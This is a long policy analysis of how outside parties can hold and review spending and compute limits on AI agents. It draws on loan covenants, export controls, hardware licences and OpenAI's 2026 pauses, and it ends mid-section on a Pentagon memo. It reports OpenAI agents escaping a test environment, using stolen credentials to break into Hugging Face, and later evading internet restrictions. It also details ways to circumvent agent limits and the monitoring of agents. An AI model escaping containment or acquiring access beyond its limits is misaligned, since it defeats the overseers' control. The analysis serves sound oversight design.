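Many members of Congress voted against raising the debt limit, and the House of Representatives passed the 2002 increase by 215 votes to 214. But Congress also made increases easier to approve. In several years, House rules treated an increase as passed once Congress had agreed a budget, without a separate vote. A 2011 law made nearing the limit a ground for raising it, by allowing the limit to rise in stages after the president certified that the debt was within $100 billion of it.

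Refusing to raise the debt ceiling is hard because the request comes so late. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation explains that a higher ceiling only lets the Treasury pay for what elected officials have already committed to, and doesn't authorise new spending. It cites a 2023 Moody's Analytics estimate that even a short breach could eliminate 2 million jobs. By the time Congress votes, refusing would do more immediate damage than agreeing. An agent that signs contracts before asking for the money would put its approver in the same position.

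However, this record is poor evidence about outsiders. Congress passes the tax and spending laws that create the borrowing, then votes on whether to allow it. It is therefore more like a deployer's own board than an independent signer, and its record is mostly evidence against self-binding.

### Lenders who let borrowers off

Business loans are a closer comparison, because the lender is a separate party with its own money at risk. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep meeting. *The Loan Covenant Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2020) describes a 2006 contract that required Lifetime Brands to keep certain debts to no more than three times its yearly earnings. If a borrower breaches a covenant, the lender can demand its money back at once, but it can also waive that right.

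Breaches are common, but lenders enforce few of them. In the confidential data that Chodorow-Reich and Falato studied, about a quarter of loans breached a covenant in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and a third did in each year of the crisis. *Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that lenders enforced 11 percent of breaches in 5,171 loan deals from 1996 to 2008, with the rate ranging from 5 to 18 percent over time. The exact figure is uncertain because a lender and borrower may already have changed a threshold without the researchers knowing. One lender wrote in 1975 that it refused, or asked for something in return, in no more than about 5 percent of cases, which fits the estimate.

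Many of these waivers are sensible. Lenders often set covenants tightly to get an early look at a borrower in trouble, and they may find only one bad quarter. Demanding repayment could ruin a company that would have paid in full. Sometimes the covenant itself was wrong. Luneva (2025) notes that most renegotiations change a covenant's level or definition for the long term instead of excusing a single breach, and studies how much better the new contracts work. A purchasing agent's ceiling could also be wrong if the clinics agreed to it before anyone knew how much stock they would need.

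Other findings are harder to defend as good judgement. Bird and colleagues found that lenders enforced less often when the borrower could easily get money elsewhere or when they had recently let the same borrower off. Enforcement also depended partly on how much the bank needed its money. During the crisis, according to Chodorow-Reich and Falato, the weakest banks were over 20 percentage points more likely than the strongest to cut a loan after a breach, even when the borrowers looked alike.

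An outside party may also allow an increase to protect future business. *Private Equity and Debt Contract Enforcement* (Haque and Kleymenova, 2023) found that companies backed by private equity firms, which buy and sell whole companies, broke covenants more often than similar companies but lost less credit when they did. In an earlier version, Haque and Kleymenova linked this leniency to lenders' repeated deals with the same private equity firms. A payment firm that wants to keep the supplier's account has a similar motive to be lenient, on top of any fee it earns from the agent's spending.

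Getting several busy parties to act is difficult, which is another reason to make refusal the default under k-of-n approval. When several lenders share a loan, they vote on whether to enforce a breach, and groups with more restrictive voting rules were 4 percentage points less likely to enforce one. If those lenders fail to act, the borrower is let off. Under k-of-n approval, the signers have to vote for an increase, so if they fail to act, the limit stays where it is.

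### Why a high approval rate proves little

The approval rate depends partly on what the company asks for, so a high rate does not prove capture, meaning that the holder of the limit has come to serve the company it should restrain. Suppose one holder receives 96 good requests and 4 bad ones and judges them all correctly, approving 96 percent. Another receives 50 good requests and 50 bad ones and refuses only ten of the bad ones. Its approval rate is lower, at 90 percent, but it has allowed 40 bad increases while the first holder allowed none.

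As with the nuclear reviews, the rate also misses the bad requests that companies never make and those they fix before a decision.

How a holder decides is more informative than how often it refuses. Morgan Stanley might have recorded no refusals simply because its customers were careful, but its staff cleared warnings within seconds, which is much stronger evidence that nobody was checking them. Similarly, the lenders' leniency toward borrowers who brought them more business is better evidence about their independence than their low enforcement rate.

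The clinics could test their reviewer more directly by using requests whose right answer they already know, as Gujarat's colleges did by taking their own measurements. The supplier and the clinics could agree to slip in an occasional invented request with a serious flaw, such as an order log that doesn't match the payment firm's ledger. If the reviewer approves it, they learn that the reviewer can miss serious flaws, which might not be apparent from years of approval statistics.

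### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

A reviewer willing to refuse an increase still needs to find out what is wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

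OpenAI later dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who made their objections public on 8 October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the true reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

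Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that colleagues would keep quiet, and Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR.

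OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it has not said publicly what else happened. The company says it remains committed to outside evaluators and agrees with the letter's recommendations.

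The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employer may have good reasons for not publishing what it knows about former staff, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. But under either account, OpenAI could dismiss METR's main technical contact under confidentiality rules that OpenAI itself wrote and interpreted. Whoever takes that job next will probably be more careful about what they say, even if the dismissals were justified.

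METR did get access to internal records, though, and Korbak himself credits it with revealing the scale of the attack. Outsiders can learn a lot when a company lets them in, but they have no right to stay or to keep talking to the people who know most.

### Making refusal more likely

The supplier can pay for the reviewer without choosing one. It could pay a flat fee into a fund controlled by the clinics' representative, who could then draw a reviewer at random from a list both sides had already accepted. The reviewer would receive the same fee for approving or refusing an increase, plus a bonus if later checks confirmed their findings. The evidence from Gujarat supports these measures together better than it supports any one alone, so a deployer that adopted the flat fee but still chose the reviewer would be relying on an arrangement nobody has tested.

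The terms of appointment should also protect the reviewer after an unwelcome decision. A fixed term of two or three years would do this if the supplier could not end it early and had no say in renewing it. A permanent appointment would go too far, because the reviewer would have more time to become friendly with the supplier or stop looking closely.

The contract also needs to cover the reviewer's access to information. If the reviewer gets the ledger directly from the payment firm, no employee can be blamed for disclosing it. For information that only the supplier's staff have, the contract could list the records the reviewer may see, name the people who may answer questions without first getting permission, and have an outsider examine any attempt to discipline them for answering. It should also specify what must stay secret, because vague rules let a company punish honest disclosure and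 give careless employees an excuse.

Publishing the reasons for each decision has the least direct evidence behind it. It would still let the clinics compare each decision with earlier ones, making it harder for one exception to lead unnoticed to the next, as seems to happen with lenders. The reviewer should also publish refusals, leaving out business secrets, so that a supplier can't keep taking the same weak case to new reviewers.

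Refusing increases by default protects the clinics from a holder that is slow or distracted, but not from one that feels it has no choice but to approve. The supplier should therefore have to apply before its agent gets close to the ceiling, while there is still time to refuse without leaving anyone short of syringes. Smaller decisions would also help. Gujarat's regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for modest violations, and lenders seldom call in a whole loan over one bad quarter. Refusing is much easier for a reviewer who can allow $1 million a month instead of the $5 million requested, or approve the increase for one product and refuse it for gloves.

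## Can a deployer extend an agent's reach without raising its limit?

A reviewer who is willing to refuse an increase achieves little if the supplier never has to ask for one. Even if someone else controls the $500,000-a-month ceiling, the supplier still decides how many agents it runs, whom it employs, which companies it owns and how it describes the work. Sceptics conclude that the ceiling is mostly a formality. Supporters reply that every way around it costs something, and that the ceiling works if evading it costs more than the $1 million the supplier would gain from a raise. Several ways around it cost much less than that, and some break no promise unless the contract mentions them.

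### More agents and more hands

The simplest way to extend an agent's reach is to split its spending. The agent may not make a single payment above $20,000, but it could pay for a $60,000 order in three parts. Those payments would still count toward its monthly total, so the supplier could start a second agent with its own $500,000 ceiling. If the card issuer adds the two agents' spending together, the supplier could have a subsidiary run the second agent.

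The best reply is to apply one total to all related companies, which requires a test of which companies are related. American export law has such a test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, restricts exports to the foreign companies on its lists, but traditionally this did not cover a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 percent. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes add up, so 30 percent and 20 percent together are enough, and that the test also applies through intermediate companies. If a listed firm owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of a buyer, the restrictions cover the buyer, even though the listed firm's indirect share is only 30 percent.

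However, the test counts only ownership, so a firm that chooses another company's directors but owns 49 percent of it doesn't automatically bring that company under the rule. The clinics' contract should therefore cover any company that the supplier owns, controls or pays to buy on its behalf. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) also kept the American rule suspended until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the United States and China runs out.

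The supplier could also leave the agent's limit alone and have people make the extra payments. The agent would draft the extra orders, and two clerks, each earning $80,000 a year, would pay for them from the company's ordinary account. For $160,000 a year (an invented figure, like the others for the supplier), the company would get most of the benefit of raising the limit tenfold. A contractor could do the clerks' job just as well.

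To stop this, the contract could count every order the agent recommends, whoever pays. But a clerk who really examines each order is a safeguard, so the contract might instead count only orders that staff approve unchanged. The holder of the limit would then need the agent's drafts as well as the final orders.

Computation also has substitutes. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, studied laws that count only the computation used in training. They estimate that a developer can usually match a model's ability with about a hundredth of the training computation by using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer. An agent's monthly budget has the opposite gap, because it counts the computation used for answers but not for training. The supplier could rent a better-trained model and probably get more out of the same 10^20 FLOP. The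 suggested rule that a budget increase ends when the supplier changes the model should therefore apply to the original budget too.

### Calling it something else, somewhere else

If a limit covers only one category of activity, a deployer may be able to avoid it by relabelling its work as another. A now-revoked American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training but didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, because it measurably improved performance at about that level.

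That would create a new threshold that developers could stay under. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 1.2 × 10^25, or 13 percent of the original amount. The official count would remain 9 × 10^25, although the true total would exceed 10^26. California avoids this problem by counting all fine-tuning.

Relabelling and relocation occurred together on a much larger scale under American limits on chip exports. In October 2023 BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries for entities headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing time, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). As controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service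 outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Standard reports that by August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was near zero, but some Chinese companies were renting its chips abroad. Someone tracking only sales would have thought the limit was fully effective.

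On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

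The rule adds up the computing power across linked data centres, meaning those networked to share work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS expects exporters to keep records of who owns or controls the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't supply that information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict trade with them.

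A customer might avoid this rule by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, staying under the threshold at each one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which gives companies a reason to describe their work that way, though they have to file reports and can't include generative models. BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, so its authority to act without one is open to challenge. The rule is less than three weeks old, and existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

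The clinics can copy the decision to follow the user instead of the equipment. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the questions a company now has to answer, including who ultimately benefits from the computing, whether an intermediary is involved and whether the use has changed. The clinics' representative could ask the same questions about an agent, and would have an easier job than BIS because the supplier wants the clinics' business and the clinics can refuse to sign unless it opens its records.

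### Waiting for prices to fall

The supplier's agent can also gain reach without the supplier doing anything, because a fixed spending limit buys more when computation gets cheaper. Suppose the agent may spend $1,000 a month on computation and each negotiation takes 50 cents' worth, so it can run 2,000 negotiations. If the price of computation falls tenfold, the same $1,000 pays for 20,000.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Among the models offering the best value, the cost fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. On the science test, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and only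 1.7 for the lowest, so a supplier whose agent needs near-frontier ability gains most by waiting.

| Yearly fall in price | What $1,000 buys after one year, at the original prices | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $1,700 | $2,890 |
| 5 times | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 times | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 31 times | $31,000 | $961,000 |

The last row probably overstates what will happen, because such a fast fall in price is hard to sustain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but doubted that the fastest falls would persist. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates are lower than some earlier ones partly because newer models use more tokens per question, which a price per token doesn't capture.

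What an agent can do on a fixed budget grows more slowly when the budget is set in FLOP than when it is set in dollars. Cheaper chips let $1,000 buy more computation, but they don't change what 10^20 FLOP can do. Only better methods let an agent do more with the same FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their figure for the science test as 3.22, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and warns that the estimate rests on two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period.

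The cost of running frontier models, however, has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. A supplier that always rents the newest model may therefore get fewer negotiations for its $1,000. But a more capable agent would conduct each one, so the clinics would still be exposed to something they had not agreed to.

The spending ceiling is much less affected, since gloves don't become ten times cheaper every year. For the compute budget, the natural reply is to schedule reductions:

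next year's budget = this year's budget ÷ yearly gain in efficiency

With a gain of 3.22, the agent's 10^20 FLOP a month would fall to about 3.1 × 10^19. But if the true gain were 1.54, the agent could do 48 percent of its original work after one year and 23 percent after two. If it were 6.75, the agent could do 2.1 times as much after one year and 4.4 times as much after two.

Measuring the gain would be better than forecasting it. Every quarter, the holder could run the agent on the same set of purchasing tasks and reset the budget based on what those tasks cost. But the supplier would then have a reason to make the agent wasteful during the test, because expensive tasks would justify a larger budget. The model provider's records of what ordinary orders cost would help expose this.

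Whether a limit should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. As methods improve, the European Commission would have to lower its training threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, but it would probably raise the threshold to cover only the most advanced models.

### Powers that cost nothing

An agent can also gain new powers without using any money or computation. Suppose the clinics' agent opens a free account with a wholesaler and gets 30 days to pay for each order. The agent has spent nothing, but it can now borrow, which the supplier had forbidden.

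*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) builds a general argument from cases like this. In its main counterexample, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated cloud computer that can only read data. The agent places the right order, pays the right price and receives what it ordered, so every check on the purchase passes. But the login that comes with the computer has administrator powers and can affect outside networks, which gives the agent far more power than anyone intended.

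No check confined to the purchase can solve this. Two orders could have identical records even though one returns a harmless login and the other an administrator's. A check based only on the records must treat the orders alike, so it either approves the administrator's login or refuses the harmless one. A lower spending ceiling doesn't help, because the price may be zero. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent limited to one active helper signs up for four free ones under four names.

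Refunds create a similar gap. If an agent buys a $20 login, gets a refund and buys another, the ledger shows $20 spent, but the agent has two logins if the seller never cancelled the first.

Adding more numerical limits catches some of these cases, such as the four helpers, but not all of them. For example, a company might let an agent either read confidential data or publish to the internet, but not both, because an agent that could do both could leak the data. Zhu and Wang therefore check each new resource against everything the agent already has.

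1. Before the agent orders anything, the software checks the request against a signed statement of what the agent may acquire, and reserves any money needed.
2. It sends the order. Whatever comes back goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
3. The software asks the provider what the resource can actually do. If some detail is missing, it assumes the worst case that the evidence allows, or keeps the resource locked if it can't establish one.
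4. It adds the resource to the list of everything active under the same controller and tests the whole list against the limits.
5. If the list passes, the agent gets a reference that lets it use the resource through the software, without ever seeing the password.

The software checks again at each use. It removes a resource from the list only when it has reliable evidence that nobody can use it any more, so a refund alone isn't enough.

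In simulations, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which saw only the information available before or during a purchase, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang designed the cases to produce this result, so it illustrates their argument but doesn't estimate how often real purchases go wrong. In a small trial on a local machine, the system blocked all 16 unsafe attempts to start a program. Zhu and Wang did not test it with live cloud providers.

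They also looked for the 39 facts their check needs in each of 32 parts of published standards and tests, including AP2, the agent payments protocol. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were unavailable. In their plan for AP2 purchases, the company that supplies the resource provides 13 of the 39 facts, and the checking software works out another 18. A holder would therefore need that company's cooperation as well as the software to run this check today.

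### Who would control the vault?

Zhu and Wang designed the system to restrain an agent. They assume an attacker who controls the agent's plans but can't tamper with the vault or forge the signed statement of the agent's limits. A deployer that owned the vault and signed the statement could sign another with higher limits.

A less obvious way for the supplier to extend an agent's reach is to appoint a second issuer. The system keeps one total for all permissions that have the same issuer, the same ultimate controller and the same version of the policy, so an agent cannot restart the count by getting a new permission from the same issuer. But a second issuer would start a separate total, so the clinics' contract would have to name one issuer and forbid the supplier from appointing another.

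The clinics' representative could be that issuer, while an independent security firm ran the vault. The firm would have to be trustworthy, because it would have access to the supplier's accounts, and reliable, because it would need to respond at any hour. A cloud company could run the vault for its own services more cheaply, but it would see only what the agent did on those services and would earn more when the agent used them.

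Even then, an employee could open an account by hand and give the agent the password. The system's guarantees depend on every new resource passing through the vault, and software can't make the supplier's staff use it.

### What each reply catches

| Reply | What it stops | What it misses | What the holder needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total across related companies | Splitting among agents or subsidiaries; moving work to a sister company abroad | Independent contractors, unless the contract names them | Who owns, controls and benefits from each company, and what each one spends |
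| Limits on several quantities | Swapping one counted resource for another; free helpers, if the number of agents is one of the quantities | Anything nobody counts; dangerous combinations | A reliable count of each quantity |
| Scheduled reductions | Gains from falling prices and better methods | A sudden jump between reviews | What a fixed set of tasks costs now |
| A duty to report new resources | Free accounts, access that survives a refund, new providers and contractors | Whatever the supplier conceals | A full list of resources, and outside records to check it against |

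The related-company total and the duty to report depend on each other, because the holder can't add up the spending of a subsidiary it doesn't know about, and reporting a new subsidiary does little good if its spending doesn't count toward the total. The clinics could require the supplier to report any new account, login, agent, provider or contractor before the agent uses it. A later report would come too late if a new account let the agent borrow on its first day.

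The supplier could lie, but these terms would turn a lawful workaround into a breach. If the contract covers only the agent's card, the supplier can hire two clerks to pay for the agent's orders without breaking it. Once the contract counts those orders, the supplier has to hide them. With a $3 million fine and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the plan's expected cost rises from $160,000 to $910,000. That is still less than the $1 million the supplier would gain, but a three-in-ten chance of discovery would raise the cost to $1.06 million.

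Checks on the supplier's reports therefore matter more than a longer list of things to report. The payment firm, the model provider and the clinics each have records the supplier can't edit, and a wholesaler could confirm which accounts are in the supplier's name. But a contractor paid from an account at an unknown bank would be much harder to find.

A limit on results would avoid much of this investigation. The contract could forbid the supplier, and anyone buying for it, from buying more than a fifth of the surgical gloves sold in a region in a month. This limit would apply whether an agent, a clerk or a subsidiary placed the orders, and whatever price the agent had negotiated. The holder would need regional sales figures from distributors, who may not want to share them, and each kind of harm would need its own limit.

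## What outside approval costs and how it can be abused

An outside approver's decisions matter more when the limit is harder to get around. Critics of outside approval expect it to do more harm than it prevents, because it delays good increases and gives the approver a power it can misuse. Supporters expect more harm from the increases that deployers would make on their own.

For ordinary requests, delay is fairly cheap. If a good increase is worth $1 million a year to everyone combined, a 30-day review costs about $82,000. The clinic supplier's tenfold raise would cost everyone combined $3 million. If reviewers nearly always judge correctly, reviews save more than they cost once about 2.7 percent of requests are that bad. If one request in ten is that bad, ten reviews save $3 million, while delaying the nine good requests costs about $740,000. Misuse of the holder's power would then have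 to cost more than about $2.3 million to outweigh the savings. Nobody knows what share of requests for AI agents are bad, and an emergency changes these figures a good deal.

### When the agent can't wait

Suppose the clinics' main wholesaler has a computer failure on the 20th of the month and stops delivering. The agent could restore supplies by buying from dozens of smaller sellers, but it has $20,000 left for the month and needs $120,000. Each day without supplies costs the clinics $40,000 in cancelled appointments, and even a hurried review takes five days.

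The contract could bar any increase until the review is over. It could let the supplier add up to $100,000 for seven days without approval. Or it could let the supplier raise the ceiling by any amount, with a penalty if a later review finds the increase unjustified.

Acting before approval is dangerous because a supplier may falsely call an ordinary bargain an emergency. Suppose such a claim wastes the whole $100,000 under the temporary rule, but does $2 million of harm if the increase has no cap.

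| Rule | Cost of a real emergency | Cost of a false claim | Average, if one claim in ten is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse until reviewed | $200,000 | 0 | $180,000 |
| Allow $100,000 for seven days | 0 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Allow any rise now, penalise later | 0 | $2 million | $200,000, if the penalty deters nobody |

With these figures, the temporary rise is better than refusal unless more than two thirds of claims are false. An uncapped rise is worse than refusal if more than one claim in eleven is false, so the result depends heavily on the penalty.

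That penalty is hard to set. If a false claim earns the supplier $200,000 and reviewers catch half of them, the penalty must exceed $400,000 to deter false claims. Suppose the contract sets it at $500,000, and reviewers wrongly condemn one honest claim in ten. An honest claim then costs the supplier an average of $50,000 in penalties. If the supplier bears a fifth of the clinics' losses, doing nothing for five days costs it $40,000, so it would leave the clinics waiting rather than make an honest claim.

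A small temporary rise may be too small for a large emergency. If the agent needed an extra $300,000, the allowance would cover a third of it. But the agent could buy the most urgent items first, which would probably prevent more than a third of the harm while reviewers considered the rest of the request. The clinics could also place some orders themselves.

Faster technology would help only a little. In *flexHEG*, a talk on governing AI chips, Davidad proposes that chips should be able to receive new rules perhaps every ten minutes, partly to respond to an AI catastrophe, but people would still have to agree on the rules first.

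### Temporary rises that never end

If the supplier can claim another $100,000 whenever the last allowance expires, it can make 52 claims a year, adding $5.2 million to an annual total of $6 million without any review. It would be worse if each rise were 20 percent of the current ceiling. Thirteen in a row would multiply the ceiling more than tenfold, which is more than the supplier originally wanted.

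A yearly cap would limit this. With three emergency rises a year, each measured from the reviewed ceiling, the supplier could add at most $300,000, or 5 percent. The cap should cover any twelve consecutive months, or the supplier could use three rises in late December and three more in January. It should also cover all the supplier's agents and related companies together.

The cap would make a fourth real emergency wait for a review. The contract could shorten that wait by letting two signers approve a further rise within a day. A supplier that has used all three rises by June may just need a higher ceiling, and should apply for one in the usual way.

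The contract should define an emergency by an event that someone else can confirm, such as a wholesaler's failure. Running out of money shouldn't count, since the supplier can arrange that whenever it likes.

Approvers can also abuse extensions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips whose rules expire after, say, three months unless some of the approvers extend them. All the approvers might agree on stricter rules, while one or two secretly sign an extension of the old ones and keep using them in their own data centres. Those chips would have no way to detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips report which version they run, or keeping each approver's key in a device that won't sign two conflicting versions. For the clinics, a numbered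 list of emergency rises, kept by the payment firm and open to every signer, would give much the same protection.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. AI developers often say they cannot delay their work, so these stops are useful evidence about how long a leading developer can pause.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published this account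 on 18 August. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

The second pause came after an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October.

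Both pauses make it harder to believe that a five-day review would ruin a frontier developer. Waiting for an increase should usually be less disruptive than a pause, because existing work continues.

But OpenAI chose both pauses itself. It decided what to stop, kept other research going, and could have restarted whenever it wanted. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. An outsider might impose a delay at a much worse time, such as just before a rival's release, and the pauses aren't evidence that OpenAI would accept that. They also interrupted research, so they are little evidence of how a pause would affect clinics that rely on an agent for next week's syringes.

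OpenAI still decides how long the resulting restrictions last. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company hasn't described those safeguards.

One procedure from August is worth copying. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So a company can arrange for people to make a decision like this in about an hour, at any time of day. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computation being monitored. An emergency reviewer for the clinics would need less equipment but would still have to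 be awake overnight.

### What a holder could do with the keys

A holder that can only refuse increases can do only limited damage. On the supplier's panel, the association of other local buyers might vote against a good increase to hold back a competitor, but the agent would keep its limit of $500,000 a month, and the other four signers could outvote the association.

Compute licences are more dangerous because they expire, so whoever signs them can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says that a licence required for any use of a chip is effectively a remote off-switch. A government could use that switch against a company that had criticised the government, or against a competitor of a company it favoured. If one country controlled the licences for most of the world's advanced chips, it could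 threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute.

A key holder could also target one party without refusing it a licence by name. In Aarne and Petrie's example, several states might adopt a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by another state, to force that state to share its technology. They also worry that an approver could find a way round the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign for everybody else's, stopping its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

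Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every key used to sign licences for chips with embedded off-switches, those chips would stop working permanently, because nobody can replace the public key wired into them. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places. A broken connection between the chips and the authoriser is less serious, because licences lasting several days would give people time to send new ones by satellite or carry them in on a storage device.

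More backups make a key harder to lose but easier to steal. Splitting the power to issue licences among several keys reduces both risks, as long as a licence doesn't need all of them. Suppose there are five keys, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being lost for good. If every licence needs all five, there is a 4.9 percent chance that all the chips stop. If any three are enough, the chance is about one in 100,000, and a thief still has to steal three keys.

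### Many approvers and a guaranteed minimum

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which rely on the guarantee processors described earlier, include two main protections against abuse. One is requiring approval from several parties. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. A majority can extend the current rules, so no single member can shut everything down by refusing to agree on new ones. With only three members, however, two could act together against the third.

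Requiring more signatures for a change makes new restrictions harder to impose, but requiring more signatures on a licence to keep running makes a shutdown easier, because fewer parties have to refuse. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. That protects users well but limits deployers poorly, since a deployer would need only one friendly government.

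It would be better to require fewer signatures for keeping a chip running than for raising its limit. One of five could be enough to keep it running at its existing level, while an increase would need three. No single government could then shut a company down or let it expand.

The second protection is a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. If a licence expired or the approvers disagreed, the chip would keep running at that minimum instead of stopping. The minimum could allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world, on the reasoning that criminals could get that much computing anyway. It could also allow specific jobs that authorities had signed as safe, such as answering questions with a named model and its safeguards. A hospital could then keep using an approved model even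 if a foreign government refused to renew its licences.

Petrie and Aarne raise the main objection themselves, which is that nobody could fix a flaw in the minimum without the users' cooperation. If authorities could force a repair on every chip, they could also force a change that removed the minimum. If a flaw let thousands of chips pose as many small groups while working together on one large model, the users exploiting it would have the least reason to install the repair.

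Approving a named model forever is similarly risky because people may not discover what it can do until long after its release. The minimum level of approval is also hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous minimum leaves little to govern, while a very low one is almost the same as having none. Starting with a low minimum seems safer, since authorities could add approved jobs later but could never withdraw them. A low minimum would keep a clinic's software running but wouldn't protect a frontier developer from a politically motivated shutdown.

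Davidad adds two safeguards that don't require permanent permission to compute. Authorities would have to disclose every policy that restricts a chip, so they couldn't use a secret policy to shut someone down. They could also adopt updates that permanently rule out certain future restrictions. Aarne and Petrie like the second idea but doubt that anyone could write a precise technical rule against, for example, disadvantaging a particular state.

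### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can misuse its power to loosen limits as well as its power to tighten them. The clearest recent case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, and the documents from both sides support that reading. However, the dispute concerned permissions, meaning what the military could use AI for, rather than budgets for money or computing.

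On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told its leaders to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to contracts for AI services. The department also wrote in its memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

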